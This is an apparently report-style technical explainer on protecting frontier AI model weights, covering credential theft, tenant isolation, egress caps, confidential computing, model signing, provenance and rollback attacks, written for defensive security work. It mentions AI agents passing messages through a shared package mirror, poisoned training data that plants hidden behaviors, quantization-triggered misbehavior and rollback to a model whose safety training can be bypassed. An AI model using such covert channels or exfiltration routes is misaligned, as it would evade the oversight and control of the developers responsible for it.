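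Revocation matters most for long-lived keys, while expiry is more useful when nobody notices the theft. If a 365-day key is stolen on a random day, the thief can use it for an average of 182 days before it expires. If the owner notices and revokes the key ten days after the theft, that average falls to just under ten days.

### Attackers who can get new tokens

These calculations assume that the thief has one token and can't get another. But an attacker who controls the machine a program runs on can request new tokens just as the program does, so he keeps his access for as long as he controls the machine. Over 30 days, he can collect 720 consecutive one-hour tokens.

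Binding a token to one client prevents a stolen copy from working on any other machine, because the client has to prove that it holds a matching private key. IDPro, an association of digital identity specialists, counts this among the most secure practices, along with revoking tokens in real time, but notes that some organizations aren't ready for either. An attacker can still use the token from the compromised machine, although the developer has a better chance of noticing the attacker there.

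Theft of a token-signing key is worse than theft of a token, because short token lifetimes then offer almost no protection. The thief can create a token for any user, with any permissions, and replace it when it expires. Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* quotes Galluzzo as warning that such attacks are much harder to detect and deal with, since the forged tokens look legitimate. The login service may have no record of issuing them, but a service that verifies tokens offline does not check its records.

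Attackers have forged credentials in this way several times. RAND recounts that the intruders in the SolarWinds breach forged Microsoft cloud authentication tokens to reach victims' cloud systems. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, which issued website certificates, and false certificates exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. A signing key was also stolen in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

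An HSM makes a signing key much harder to steal, and AWS protects customers' private signing keys the same way it protects its encryption keys. Limiting what each key can sign for reduces the damage if someone steals it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend restricting how widely systems trust each signing key and requiring every token to name the service it is for. A developer could use one key for its customer gateway and another for its research cluster, and configure each system to reject tokens signed with the other's key. Someone who stole the gateway's key could then impersonate any customer, but not a training engineer.

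### What to do after a leak

An engineer might find a working cloud key in a notebook that a colleague uploaded to a widely shared repository three weeks earlier. The order of the response steps matters because the key may already be in use.

1. Revoke the key. This may stop legitimate jobs, and it is tempting to create a replacement first and switch over gradually. That avoids an outage but gives a thief more time. For a key that can read weights, a few interrupted jobs cost less than a stolen model.
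2. Rotate it, which means issuing a new key and moving the legitimate programs over to it. If an attacker may still control one of their machines, the security team has to rebuild that machine first, or he will simply read the new key.
3. Find every copy. Deleting the key from the notebook leaves it in the repository's earlier versions, and perhaps in backups, container images and chat messages. The copies show who could have seen the key, and other secrets may be stored next to them.
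4. Check past use, starting from the day of the upload rather than the day of discovery. Investigators should look for downloads and for any accounts, keys or machines that the thief created.
5. Replace the token-signing key if the thief could have reached it or used it to forge tokens.

If the first evidence points to a stolen signing key, the developer has to replace the key first, because the thief can forge a new token for each one revoked. Every service must also stop accepting the old key, or tokens forged with it will keep working even after the login service has switched to a new one. Galluzzo advises companies to invalidate and destroy signing keys fully once they are no longer in use. Rejecting the old key also cancels every legitimate token signed with it, so all users and programs have to authenticate again.

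A developer that has never practiced replacing its signing keys may hesitate to do it in an emergency. SPIFFE's design makes replacement routine by using signing keys that last for days instead of years. The design uses two independent identity servers with separate keys, and programs accept credentials from either. If the team suspects that an attacker has one server's key, it can shut that server down and rebuild it while the other keeps running. The software that joins the two servers is less mature than the rest. According to the article, its documentation says it is not yet ready for production, although some sites use it anyway. Łaskawiec (2026), in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, compared the widely used login software Keycloak with Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft and found that automatic signing-key rotation still appeared to be on Keycloak's list of requested features.

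Google Cloud advises developers to rotate master encryption keys regularly and after any suspected incident, but a new master key doesn't protect a checkpoint whose data key a thief has already unwrapped. Even if the developer encrypts its own copy again with a new data key, a thief who has the old encrypted file and the old data key can still read the model. RAND mentions the precedent of the encryption system that protected DVDs from copying, which became permanently useless once its decryption key leaked.

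### Why people and programs should not share credentials

RAND prohibits shared accounts from SL1 upwards. Sharing accounts makes nearly every step above harder. If 12 researchers and 30 scheduled jobs use one cloud key, the log records the same name for all of them. Investigators may see that someone downloaded a checkpoint but can't tell from the key whether it was a researcher, a job or a thief. Network addresses may narrow down the source, unless the thief worked from one of the team's own machines.

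A shared key is also harder to revoke. The security team can't cut off one researcher without stopping the other 11 and all 30 jobs, so it may delay the decision while it looks for more evidence. When a researcher leaves the company, the team has to replace the key everywhere or accept that a former employee may still have it. With separate credentials, the team can revoke one in seconds without affecting the others.

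Reusing passwords is a related problem, because a leak at one company can open accounts at another. In 2012, attackers got into Dropbox with a password that an employee had also used on LinkedIn, which had itself been breached.

### Weights in memory

Encryption at rest no longer protects a model's weights once a serving program has decrypted the checkpoint and loaded them into the accelerators' memory. Guo and Tomlinson explain that producing a single token often requires loading the model's parameters again, so ordinary serving software must keep them in usable form while the model is in service. An attacker with full control of the server can read them from memory without breaking the encryption or stealing a key.

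Weights can also stay in memory after a program has finished. If the system doesn't clear an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next user of the chip may be able to read data left by the previous one. In January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw called LeftoverLocals that let one program on a machine read data from another's private accelerator memory. RAND notes that this data might include model weights.

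At SL4, RAND calls for a strict form of confidential computing in which the key that encrypts the weights is created inside the trusted hardware and never leaves it. The hardware runs only approved, signed code, which can output the model's answers but not the weights or the key. RAND warned in 2024 that the confidential computing then available for graphics processors, the most common accelerators, did not protect against physical attacks.

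For models in production at SL5, RAND proposes keeping the weights themselves inside devices similar to HSMs. These devices could run and fine-tune a model but would have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind and left open how many of them could work together on one large model.

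## How tenants and workloads are kept apart

An attacker who can't steal a key may still reach a model from another job on the same machine. A tenant is a customer, team or workload that shares infrastructure with others and should not reach their data. At a frontier developer, tenants might include outside customers, a training team, an interpretability team and AI agents running code they have just written. Giving each tenant its own data center would separate them well but leave many costly accelerators idle for part of the day, so developers and cloud companies run tenants on shared machines and put boundaries between them.

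### From one application to separate clusters

The strength of a boundary depends mostly on what the tenants on either side still share. The table lists boundaries from weakest to strongest, assuming each is configured competently.

| Boundary | What tenants still share | What one flaw can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions within one application | The program, its memory and its database | Every tenant's data in that application |
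| Containers | The operating-system kernel on each machine | Every container on the machine |
| Virtual machines | The hypervisor and the physical hardware | Every virtual machine on that hardware |
| Dedicated hosts | The network, storage and control plane | One tenant, if the flaw is in a host; every tenant, if it is in the control plane |
| Separate clusters | Whatever the operator connects to both, such as a login service | One cluster, unless the flaw is in something connected to both |

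Within a single application, the program has to check every request itself. If it skips one check, a customer who changes a conversation number in a web address may see another customer's conversation. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the usual checks on objects and functions are often inadequate for AI services, where prompts are longer and more general than the inputs to ordinary software.

A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but all the containers on a machine share the same kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and devices. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can escape one container and read the others. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who wants to reach the others has to break the hypervisor, the program that divides the physical machine. A hypervisor usually offers far fewer functions to attack than a full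 kernel. Virtual machines on the same processor can still leak information through side channels, such as small timing differences caused by a neighbor's activity.

Tenants who run unreviewed code, including AI agents that write and run code, need stronger isolation than ordinary containers provide. For them, AWS's *Tenant Isolation* recommends setting strict network rules and running containers inside very small virtual machines or on a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program.

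An attacker on a dedicated host shares the machine with no other tenants, though Alibaba Cloud notes that dedicated hosts cost more and are harder to operate at scale. The attacker may still be able to attack the control plane, the services that create, configure and schedule machines and workloads. Kubernetes is widely used software for managing containers. Its *Multi-tenancy* documentation describes a cluster as a control plane plus worker machines, and operators have to consider isolation in both. Stakater's *Kubernetes Multi-Tenancy* describes "virtual clusters", which give each tenant its own control plane but run the tenants' jobs on shared machines. This limits the damage a tenant can do by misusing its control plane, but a kernel flaw still exposes the other tenants on the same machine.

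Suppose 20 teams share 100 machines, and each machine runs containers for four teams. An attacker who escapes from one team's container can reach the jobs of three other teams. If each team has five machines to itself, the attacker can't reach any other team's jobs this way. An attacker who takes over the shared control plane can reach all 20 teams in either case, because he can start a job on any machine.

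### Sharing an accelerator

Users can share one accelerator in several ways. The simplest is to run their programs side by side under one operating system, but Colfax Research points out that one program's failure can then crash the others. With time-sharing, virtual machines take turns on the chip's computing units, and each has its own portion of memory.

Some accelerators can also be divided into hardware partitions. NVIDIA says that each partition has its own computing units, memory and cache, and that an application failing in one doesn't affect the rest. Its GB200 accelerator can run as one large unit, two partitions with 93 GB of memory each, or as many as seven with 23 GB each. NVIDIA's promise covers failures and performance, which is weaker than promising that a hostile tenant can learn nothing about the others. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025)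 cites research that found isolation problems in these partitions.

A developer gives up little by avoiding this risk for its largest models. A model of two terabytes fills at least 11 whole GB200s, so there is no spare partition to rent out. Small models and experiments are more likely to share a chip.

Even whole accelerators pass from one tenant to the next, so the system has to clear their memory between jobs. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research on Rowhammer attacks against graphics processors, in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that nearby ones change value. An attacker could use this to make another tenant's model less accurate without permission to write to it.

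### Links between accelerators

Training a large model requires many accelerators to exchange data constantly, and their networks give up some control for speed. Many use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's processor. The transfer may therefore bypass a firewall program running on the receiving machine. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), an analysis of data centers built for training, finds that the volume of internal traffic makes it less useful to divide the network into segments or inspect what passes between them. Accelerator networks also lack some of the inspection points that security standards assume.

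The boundary between tenants then depends on how the switches are configured. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a server with eight NVIDIA accelerators, whose switches can divide them into groups of one, two, four or eight. Two tenants with separate pairs could each see only their own two accelerators. But software on the host machine sets up these groups, and tenants cannot check that software or the routes it sets.

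Tenant boundaries can also differ between layers of the system. A scheduler might give two tenants separate accelerators while the network switches still let those accelerators exchange data. Red Hat's *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure* attributes most production failures on shared accelerators to mismatches like this, though Red Hat sells software for managing such systems.

Guo and Tomlinson warn that connecting data centers to train a model across them exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where an attacker could intercept or alter the traffic.

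### Checkpoint stores, caches and management controllers

Dedicated hosts separate teams strongly, but a developer may still save all the teams' checkpoints in one object store, where only that application's permissions keep the teams apart. A single rule that lets "all researchers" read a folder then exposes its checkpoints to every team. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. Separate stores for the most sensitive projects would help, as would giving each project its own encryption keys that only its programs may use.

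Inference servers can also share data between customers. To avoid repeating work, a server can use a key-value cache to store intermediate results for text it has already processed. When a new request begins with the same text, the server reuses those results and answers sooner. If customers share the cache, one of them can send a guess at the start of another's prompt and time the response. A fast response suggests that somebody recently sent the same text. This exposes prompts rather than weights, and the developer can prevent it by giving each customer a separate cache, though the server then has to repeat some computation.

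A tenant who rents a whole physical machine may be able to tamper with its firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk, so the next tenant would inherit it. The operator therefore needs to verify or reinstall the firmware between tenants. It also needs to prevent tenants from reaching the baseboard management controllers, because an intruder on the network connecting them may be able to attack one machine after another, regardless of who is renting each one.

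### Services that every tenant can reach

Engineers often separate two environments by removing every direct network route between them, then give both access to the same package mirror, which keeps local copies of public software so that jobs can install it without connecting to the internet. An attacker can then move from one environment to the mirror, and from the mirror to the other environment, even though the two look separate on a network diagram.

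The mirror can connect them in several ways:

- **Altered software.** An attacker who takes over the mirror from one environment can replace a popular package. Jobs in the other environment install it and run it with their own permissions.
- **Stored messages.** If tenants can upload packages, one can leave data on the mirror for another to collect. Two AI agents could communicate this way without any direct connection.
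- **A route outside.** The mirror has to download new packages from somewhere, so it usually has the internet access that the tenants lack. An attacker who controls it can use that access to send data out.

A shared service can connect environments that have no direct route to each other. If 20 isolated environments can all use one vulnerable mirror, an attacker could move from any of them to any other in two steps, even if an engineer has checked that none of the 190 pairs has a direct route. Cluster name services, log collectors, databases and login services can create the same kind of indirect route. Some also reveal information when working as intended. According to Alibaba Cloud, a tenant can by default ask the cluster's name service for a list of every service in the cluster.

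A developer can't do without shared services such as a package mirror, but it can limit what an attacker would gain by breaking into one. Tenants should be able to download from the mirror but not upload to it. A separate program that tenants can't contact can fetch approved packages from outside and pass them to the mirror. The most sensitive environment should have its own mirror, and every machine should check a package's signature before installing it, so that controlling the mirror isn't enough to change what runs. A review of a cluster's isolation should start with a list of the services that more than one tenant can reach, because each is a possible route between tenants.

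### How long a model takes to leave

Egress control can slow the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. Copying it out takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, but 2.3 days under a cap of 10 megabytes per second and 23 days under a cap of 1 megabyte per second.

The cap works only if certain assumptions hold, including that the thief doesn't compress the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size, and that the researchers shrank a small model to a sixteenth with little loss of accuracy. Nobody knows whether a frontier model would stay as accurate at that size, but the table shows how such compression would change the time needed to steal one.

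| Outbound limit | Full 2 TB | A quarter of the size | A sixteenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 14 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days | 1.4 days |

The cap also has to limit the total traffic across all exits. If the environment has five exits that each allow 1 megabyte per second, a thief can split the 2 TB model file between them and finish in under five days. A backup service or forgotten management connection with no cap defeats the control, as does a per-account limit if the thief can open many accounts. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a portable drive, since the whole file fits on one.

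Finally, a bandwidth cap only slows a theft, so someone also has to watch for it. Brown and colleagues estimate a thief's chance of success as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days the transfer takes. If p is 10%, stealing the uncompressed file succeeds about 9% of the time at 1 megabyte per second and 78% of the time at 10 megabytes per second. Compressing the file to a sixteenth of its size raises the thief's chance at the slower speed to 86%.

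Thiergart and colleagues want a cap on outbound data strict enough to work even if nobody notices the theft. They would enforce it in hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it. For a 2 TB model to take a year to leave, the cap would have to be about 63 kilobytes per second. Text takes up roughly four bytes per token, so that still allows nearly 16,000 tokens a second, which could support an internal research service but not a popular public one. Compressing the model to a sixteenth of its size would reduce the year to 23 days. They say in their draft that the method assumes models are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and that a developer needs other controls where this isn't true. To save capacity, a developer can discard a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the protected area, or send out a summary of results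 instead of the raw data.

The same cap slows legitimate transfers. The draft puts the systems that use the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", each within a single building. Anything too large for the cap has to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may rule out training one model across several sites. Encrypting the drives matters because the rule gives staff a routine reason to carry copies of the model around.

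### How confidential computing works

All the boundaries so far depend on the machine's operator. The operator's administrators control the hypervisor, through which they can ordinarily read a tenant's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, which matters most to a developer that rents its machines. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centers: users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and operators need to defend the machines against malicious tenants.

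Gu and colleagues reconstructed how the process works on NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, whose design is largely secret. Combined with the envelope encryption described earlier, it could protect a checkpoint as follows:

1. **Measured start.** The main processor starts a confidential virtual machine and records hashes of the software it loads. The accelerator checks that its own firmware carries NVIDIA's signature before running it.
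2. **Closing off the accelerator.** The driver inside the virtual machine and the accelerator agree on a shared secret, from which they derive session keys. The accelerator blocks the host from most of its control settings and from a protected region of its memory.
3. **Attestation.** The processor and the accelerator produce signed reports of what they have loaded. The accelerator's signature traces back to a secret burned into the chip during manufacture. A verifier checks the signatures and certificates, then compares the hashes with a list of approved values.
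4. **Key release.** If everything matches, the developer's key management service sends the virtual machine the data key for the checkpoint. A machine running altered software produces different hashes and doesn't get the key.
5. **Protected use.** The virtual machine decrypts the checkpoint in memory that the processor encrypts with a key the hypervisor never holds. It encrypts the weights again with a session key to send them to the accelerator, which decrypts them inside its protected region.
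6. **Cleaning up.** Before the accelerator's memory becomes visible to the host again, the accelerator deletes the session keys and wipes the memory.

The weights stay encrypted until hardware attestation has verified what is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a similar rule for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell accelerators, which release session keys only after attestation succeeds.

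The term "encrypted memory" is slightly misleading for accelerators. On the H100, the host cannot access the protected region, but the data in it is unencrypted. Sources disagree about Blackwell. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says Blackwell encrypts its memory, but was written without access to a Blackwell machine to test. Yin and Wang, who had one, describe the memory as isolated rather than encrypted. They found that computation on the accelerator ran at almost full speed, which fits that description, although they based the description partly on earlier work on the H100. The difference matters only if an attacker has physical access to the memory.

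Confidential computing slows work mainly when data moves between the processor and the accelerator, because each transfer must be encrypted and pass through an intermediate buffer. Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential computing vendor Phala, found that it reduced serving speed by about 1% to 28%, depending on the workload. An operator that can't read a tenant's memory also has more trouble diagnosing faults or noticing that the tenant is running an attack, so solving the first two parts of the trust dilemma makes the third worse.

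### What confidential computing leaves out

The threat model for NVIDIA's system covers an attacker who controls the host's software, taps the connection between processor and accelerator, or removes the accelerator from the machine. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider these attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A state that can obtain several machines may accept that risk, so Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection around every part of an accelerator where data exists unencrypted. Today's commercial products don't meet their requirements.

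The threat model also excludes denial of service, because whoever controls the host can always switch the host off. Side channels remain a concern, since an operator who can't read the encrypted transfers can still see when they happen. Gu and colleagues found that this timing could reveal something about the transfers' size. Where several accelerators work together, the tenant also depends on switch software it can't verify.

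Attestation proves which program started, but not that the program is safe. An approved serving program with a flaw that lets a user read its memory will leak the weights from inside the protected machine. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker might get data out by combining several operations that are each permitted, and that current products have no mechanism to prevent this. Limits on what data may leave the machine are therefore still necessary.

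The developer's own staff can also defeat the system by changing the list of approved programs. An engineer who can add a hash to the list in step 3 can have the key released to a program that copies the weights, and the hardware will correctly report that an approved program is running. Changes to the list therefore need the same two-party authorization as changes to the access rules.

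## How signed models, version control and tamper-evident logs work

Confidential computing can prove which program is running, but not that the checkpoint it loads is the one the training team produced. Inspecting the weights doesn't show this either, because a malicious change only alters some numbers among billions. In *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, says that people find out a model is malicious only when they run it. He mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a checkpoint, from which the training job then restarted.

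A developer can guard against this by recording what each checkpoint contained when the training program wrote it, which code produced it and who released it. The records are useful only if nobody can change them later without being detected.

### Signing a model made of three files

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), published in June 2025, sets a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any size and file type. Its free software implementation reached version 1.1 in October 2025, and Maruseac said in July 2026 that version 1.2 would follow soon.

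Suppose a model consists of two weight files, weights-1 and weights-2, and a configuration file, config.json, which tells the serving program how many layers the model has and how to arrange them. Signing and checking it takes five steps:

1. **Hash each file.** The signing program computes a hash of each of the three files. With the common SHA-256 function, each hash is 32 bytes long, however large the file.
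2. **List the hashes.** It writes a manifest, which is a list pairing each file's path with its hash.
3. **Sign the manifest.** It signs the whole list with a private key, so one signature covers all three files.
4. **Store the bundle.** It puts the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them into a separate file, usually named model.sig, beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
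5. **Verify before loading.** The inference server checks that an approved signer signed the manifest. It then hashes the three files again and loads the model only if every hash matches.

If an attacker changes one byte of weights-2, the server finds the following (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file on disk | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
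| weights-1 | 4c1f…a290 | 4c1f…a290 | Yes |
| weights-2 | 9be2…07d3 | e05a…61fc | No |
| config.json | 73d8…5b1e | 73d8…5b1e | Yes |

Changing one byte of the model file alters about half of the hash's 256 bits, so the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. An attacker has no practical way to find a different file with the original hash. He could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match, and he can't produce a new one without the original signer's private key. He could also sign the altered model with his own key, so the server has to check who signed as well as whether the signature is valid.

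Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a model's files were signed separately, people could mix signed files from different versions, such as new weights with an old configuration. Signing a single manifest that covers all the files prevents this, because verification fails if any file is missing or substituted. When Red Hat deleted the configuration file from a signed model, verification failed even though the weights hadn't changed.

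Adding a file to the folder also causes a failure by default, but version 1.1 introduced an option to ignore unlisted files. The option is convenient for harmless notes, but dangerous if the loading program runs any script it finds in the folder.

Hashing a 2 TB frontier model at 2 GB per second takes about 17 minutes. The software can split large files into portions and hash them in parallel, so 20 processes each working at that speed would take 50 seconds, provided the storage system can deliver 40 GB per second.

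### When to sign and when to check

Google (2025) introduced the software as a way to verify that an application uses exactly the model its developers created, but verification can detect only changes made after signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that a malicious insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. It recommends signing as early as possible and adding another signature at publication.

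According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs its models just before publishing them in its catalog. That protects customers against tampering in the catalog or during the download, but not before signing. During training, a developer could sign every checkpoint as the program saves it and verify the signature before resuming. That would have caught the interns' sabotage, as long as they couldn't sign checkpoints themselves.

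CoSAI wants users to check a model's signature as late as possible, ideally just before loading the model into memory. If a server verifies a checkpoint in shared storage at noon and loads it at one o'clock, anyone with write permission has an hour to replace it. The server can prevent this by copying the files to storage that only it can write to, then verifying and loading that copy.

The software that checks signatures can fail too. Sigstore's *Releases*, the version notes for the OMS software, record that version 1.0.1 fixed a bug in which the command-line tool, after a failed verification, also printed that verification had passed and returned a success code. A deployment script that relied on that code would have loaded an altered model. Developers can catch this kind of fault by regularly testing their deployment system with a model that has one byte changed and confirming that the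 system rejects it.

### Private keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS works with several kinds of signing key. The manifest is the same in each case, but the verifier has to trust different things.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What an attacker must steal to sign as the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | The matching public key, obtained through a trusted route | The key, which works until every verifier stops accepting it |
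| Certificate | The certificate of an authority that vouches for the developer's key | The key, which works until the certificate expires or verifiers learn that the authority has revoked it |
| Sigstore | The expected signer's identity, the name of the service that confirms it, and Sigstore's own trusted keys | Control of the signer's account or program |

A private key is the simplest choice and needs no outside service. But the developer has to deliver the public key safely to every verifier, and replace it everywhere if the private key is stolen. A certificate makes delivery easier, because verifiers who already trust the certificate authority can accept a new key without further setup. With both methods, the developer still has to guard a long-lived key, preferably in a hardware module. The signing software has supported these modules since version 1.1.

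Sigstore, an open-source signing project, uses a new key each time. Sigstore's *Security model* describes the process, which for a training job would work like this:

1. The job creates a new pair of keys in memory.
2. It proves who it is to an identity provider and receives a signed token. An engineer would log in with her usual account, while the job can use its workload identity.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that connects the key to that identity for a short time.
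4. It signs the manifest, then records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures, which returns a signed timestamp.
5. It discards the private key.

The certificate has probably expired by the time a server checks the model, so the server uses the timestamp to confirm that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. No long-lived signing key is left on the training machine for an attacker to steal.

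The identity in the certificate can be specific. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), an automated job on GitHub signs under a name that includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch. An inference server can therefore require a signature from the release workflow on the main branch, which is much stricter than accepting one from any employee. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to specify both an IBM email address and IBM's own identity provider. Without the second check, they would depend on every other provider to verify that address properly.

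Sigstore shifts the risk from keys to accounts and to its own services. An attacker who takes over a signer's account can sign anything that account may sign. Sigstore's *Threat Model* adds that an attacker who controls Fulcio can issue certificates in anyone's name. These certificates would appear in a second public log, where the real owners could find them if they monitored it.

A frontier developer may not want to use the public logs for internal checkpoints, because the entries could reveal when it trains models and its workflow names. Version 1.1 also works with private Sigstore installations, which keep the entries confidential. However, the developer's own administrators then run both the certificate authority and the log, so the developer has to make sure that no single person controls both.

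### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A Sigstore signature proves only that someone who authenticated under a certain identity signed certain files at a certain time. A developer can validly sign a model that gives dangerous answers.

Training data can also corrupt a model before anyone signs it. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model. If a model learns a hidden behavior from such documents, the signature will protect that behavior from tampering along with the rest of the model.

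A signature also doesn't prove that the signer's systems were free of attackers. Someone who controls the training machine can change the weights before the signing program hashes them. PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, written for the main public repository of Python packages, similarly warns that a signed record can show users where a package came from, but not whether to trust it.

### Provenance attestations

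A provenance attestation is a signed statement of the inputs and process used to make an artifact. For a checkpoint, it might give the hashes of the code, the container image, the datasets and the earlier checkpoint that training started from. CoSAI distinguishes provenance claims from integrity claims, which link a model to its hash, and from claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test.

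These records let a developer reject a model even when its signature is valid. For example, a deployment rule could require that the training platform made the checkpoint from reviewed code and approved data. If the security team later finds that a dataset was poisoned, it can search the attestations to find every model trained on that dataset. Maruseac describes using GUAC, an OpenSSF tool, to run this kind of search and find which models in production need retraining.

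An attestation is still a claim by whoever signed it. Under CoSAI's approach, users decide whose claims to accept and stop trusting a signer found to have made a false one. That deters companies with a reputation to lose, but not an intruder using their systems. The training platform should therefore create the attestation, so that neither the researcher nor the training code can write it. *Atlas* (2025), a research design from Intel, records each step where it happens and uses confidential computing to make false records harder to produce. Its prototype covered fine-tuning (further training) of two models far smaller than a frontier model.

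An outsider can sometimes rebuild an ordinary program from its source code and compare hashes, but this extra check is mostly unavailable for large models. Few outsiders could afford to repeat a frontier training run, and even a faithful repeat would probably produce slightly different weights, because thousands of accelerators don't always add numbers in the same order. The evidence for a checkpoint's origin therefore depends heavily on the platform that recorded it.

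### How far the proposals have got

CoSAI's governing board approved its paper in September 2025 as guidance, not a standard. The paper describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a developer signs each model. At the second, signatures also link each model to the models and data it came from. At the third, detailed attestations allow programs to enforce rules about which models may run. OMS already supports the first level, but most of what the third requires is still under development.

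The current OMS format holds only one statement per file, so a model that goes through many rounds of training and compression could collect dozens of signature files. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports a proposal to put all the statements in one file, one per line. It also reports that a new group is working on provenance from start to finish. In July 2026, Maruseac said that the proposed format was still under discussion and that contributors had to implement it before version 2 of OMS could be released.

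A server can reject a model that lacks a required attestation, such as a passed safety test. But if someone deletes an unfavorable result that the server had no record of, the server can't easily detect the deletion.

The OpenSSF group is also studying how to apply SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for judging how securely people produce software. SLSA is further along than the AI proposals. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026) announced that SLSA had reached "Graduated" status.

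Sharif's more ambitious proposal links five signed records, covering the training data, the weights, any compressed version, the deployment and each answer the model gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so an auditor could trace a single answer back to the data. The proposal is not a standard. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, and its stated expiry date was October 2, 2026.

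The draft's design also leaves some attacks open. Sharif cites research in which attackers built models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. He proposes recording how much quantization changes each layer and rejecting unusually large errors. But the errors could look normal if the attacker prepared the original weights so that ordinary rounding makes them harmful.

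Signing each answer is meant to reveal when a provider secretly serves a cheaper model than it advertised, but the provider could still attach the advertised model's hash to the cheaper model's answers. The draft includes a field for hardware attestation, which would prevent this only if the hardware withheld the signing key from any program that hadn't loaded the advertised model's weights.

### Version control as access control

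A provenance record that points to a version of the code is more useful if someone has reviewed that version. Version-control software such as Git saves changes as commits, each identified by a hash of its contents and the previous commit's identifier. Altering an old commit therefore changes every identifier after it, but someone with enough permission can still replace a whole branch (a named series of commits).

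A protected branch is one with rules that limit how people can change it. For code that trains or serves important models, a developer would want at least these:

- **No direct changes.** Nobody can add commits without going through review, or rewrite the branch's history.
- **Independent review.** Someone other than the author approves each change, and any later edit cancels the approval. Otherwise an author could have a harmless change approved and then add a malicious line.
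- **Builds only from reviewed code.** The build service accepts commits only from the protected branch, and the cluster runs only what the build service has signed. An engineer can't replace the result with a program from her laptop.
- **Review of the build instructions.** An attacker who can edit these has no need to touch the model code, because he can tell the build service to download an altered library.

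Anyone who can change the training code can change the weights, so permission to approve code is privileged access. An administrator may be able to switch off the approval rules, as with access rules. SLSA includes guidance on assessing the security of the version-control system as well as the code in it. According to PyPI, signed attestations don't remove the need to limit who can start a publishing job.

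A chain of records can then connect a reviewed commit to a model in service:

| Record | Who signs it | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | The build service | The image's hash and the commit it was built from |
| Training run | The job scheduler | The run and the hashes of its image, datasets and starting checkpoint |
| Checkpoint | The training job | The manifest's hash and the run that produced it |
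| Release | The release team | The manifest's hash and permission to put the model into service |

An investigator can follow these records back from a misbehaving model to the commit behind it, or forward from a malicious commit to every checkpoint it affected. This tracing fails if any record identifies an artifact by a changeable name instead of a hash. For example, container images often have labels such as "latest", which anyone with permission can move to a different image. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved a substituted container image.

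Reviewing every experiment would slow research badly, because researchers may try dozens of small changes a day. A developer can let unreviewed code run in a separate environment that can't read the most sensitive weights or write to the store of release checkpoints. When an experiment succeeds, the researcher submits the code for review and runs it again on the controlled platform.

### Preventing a return to an older model

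All these checks can succeed during a rollback attack, in which an attacker replaces a model with an older signed version. Suppose version 3 had a flaw that let users bypass its safety training, and version 4 fixed it. An attacker with write permission replaces the files of version 4 with those of version 3, including the old model.sig. The hashes match and the signature is genuine, because the developer did sign version 3.

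OMS alone doesn't stop someone from replacing a model with an older signed version. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the specification, they still planned to add a field for the model's version. Even with that field, a server would need a way to check which version is current.

A separate signed release record can provide that information:

1. The release team signs a short record with a release number, the hash of the approved model's manifest and an expiry date. Release 12 might approve version 4 until the following Friday.
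2. The inference server remembers the highest release number it has accepted and rejects any record with a lower one.
3. It also rejects expired records. This stops an attacker from blocking new records and leaving the server on an old release indefinitely.
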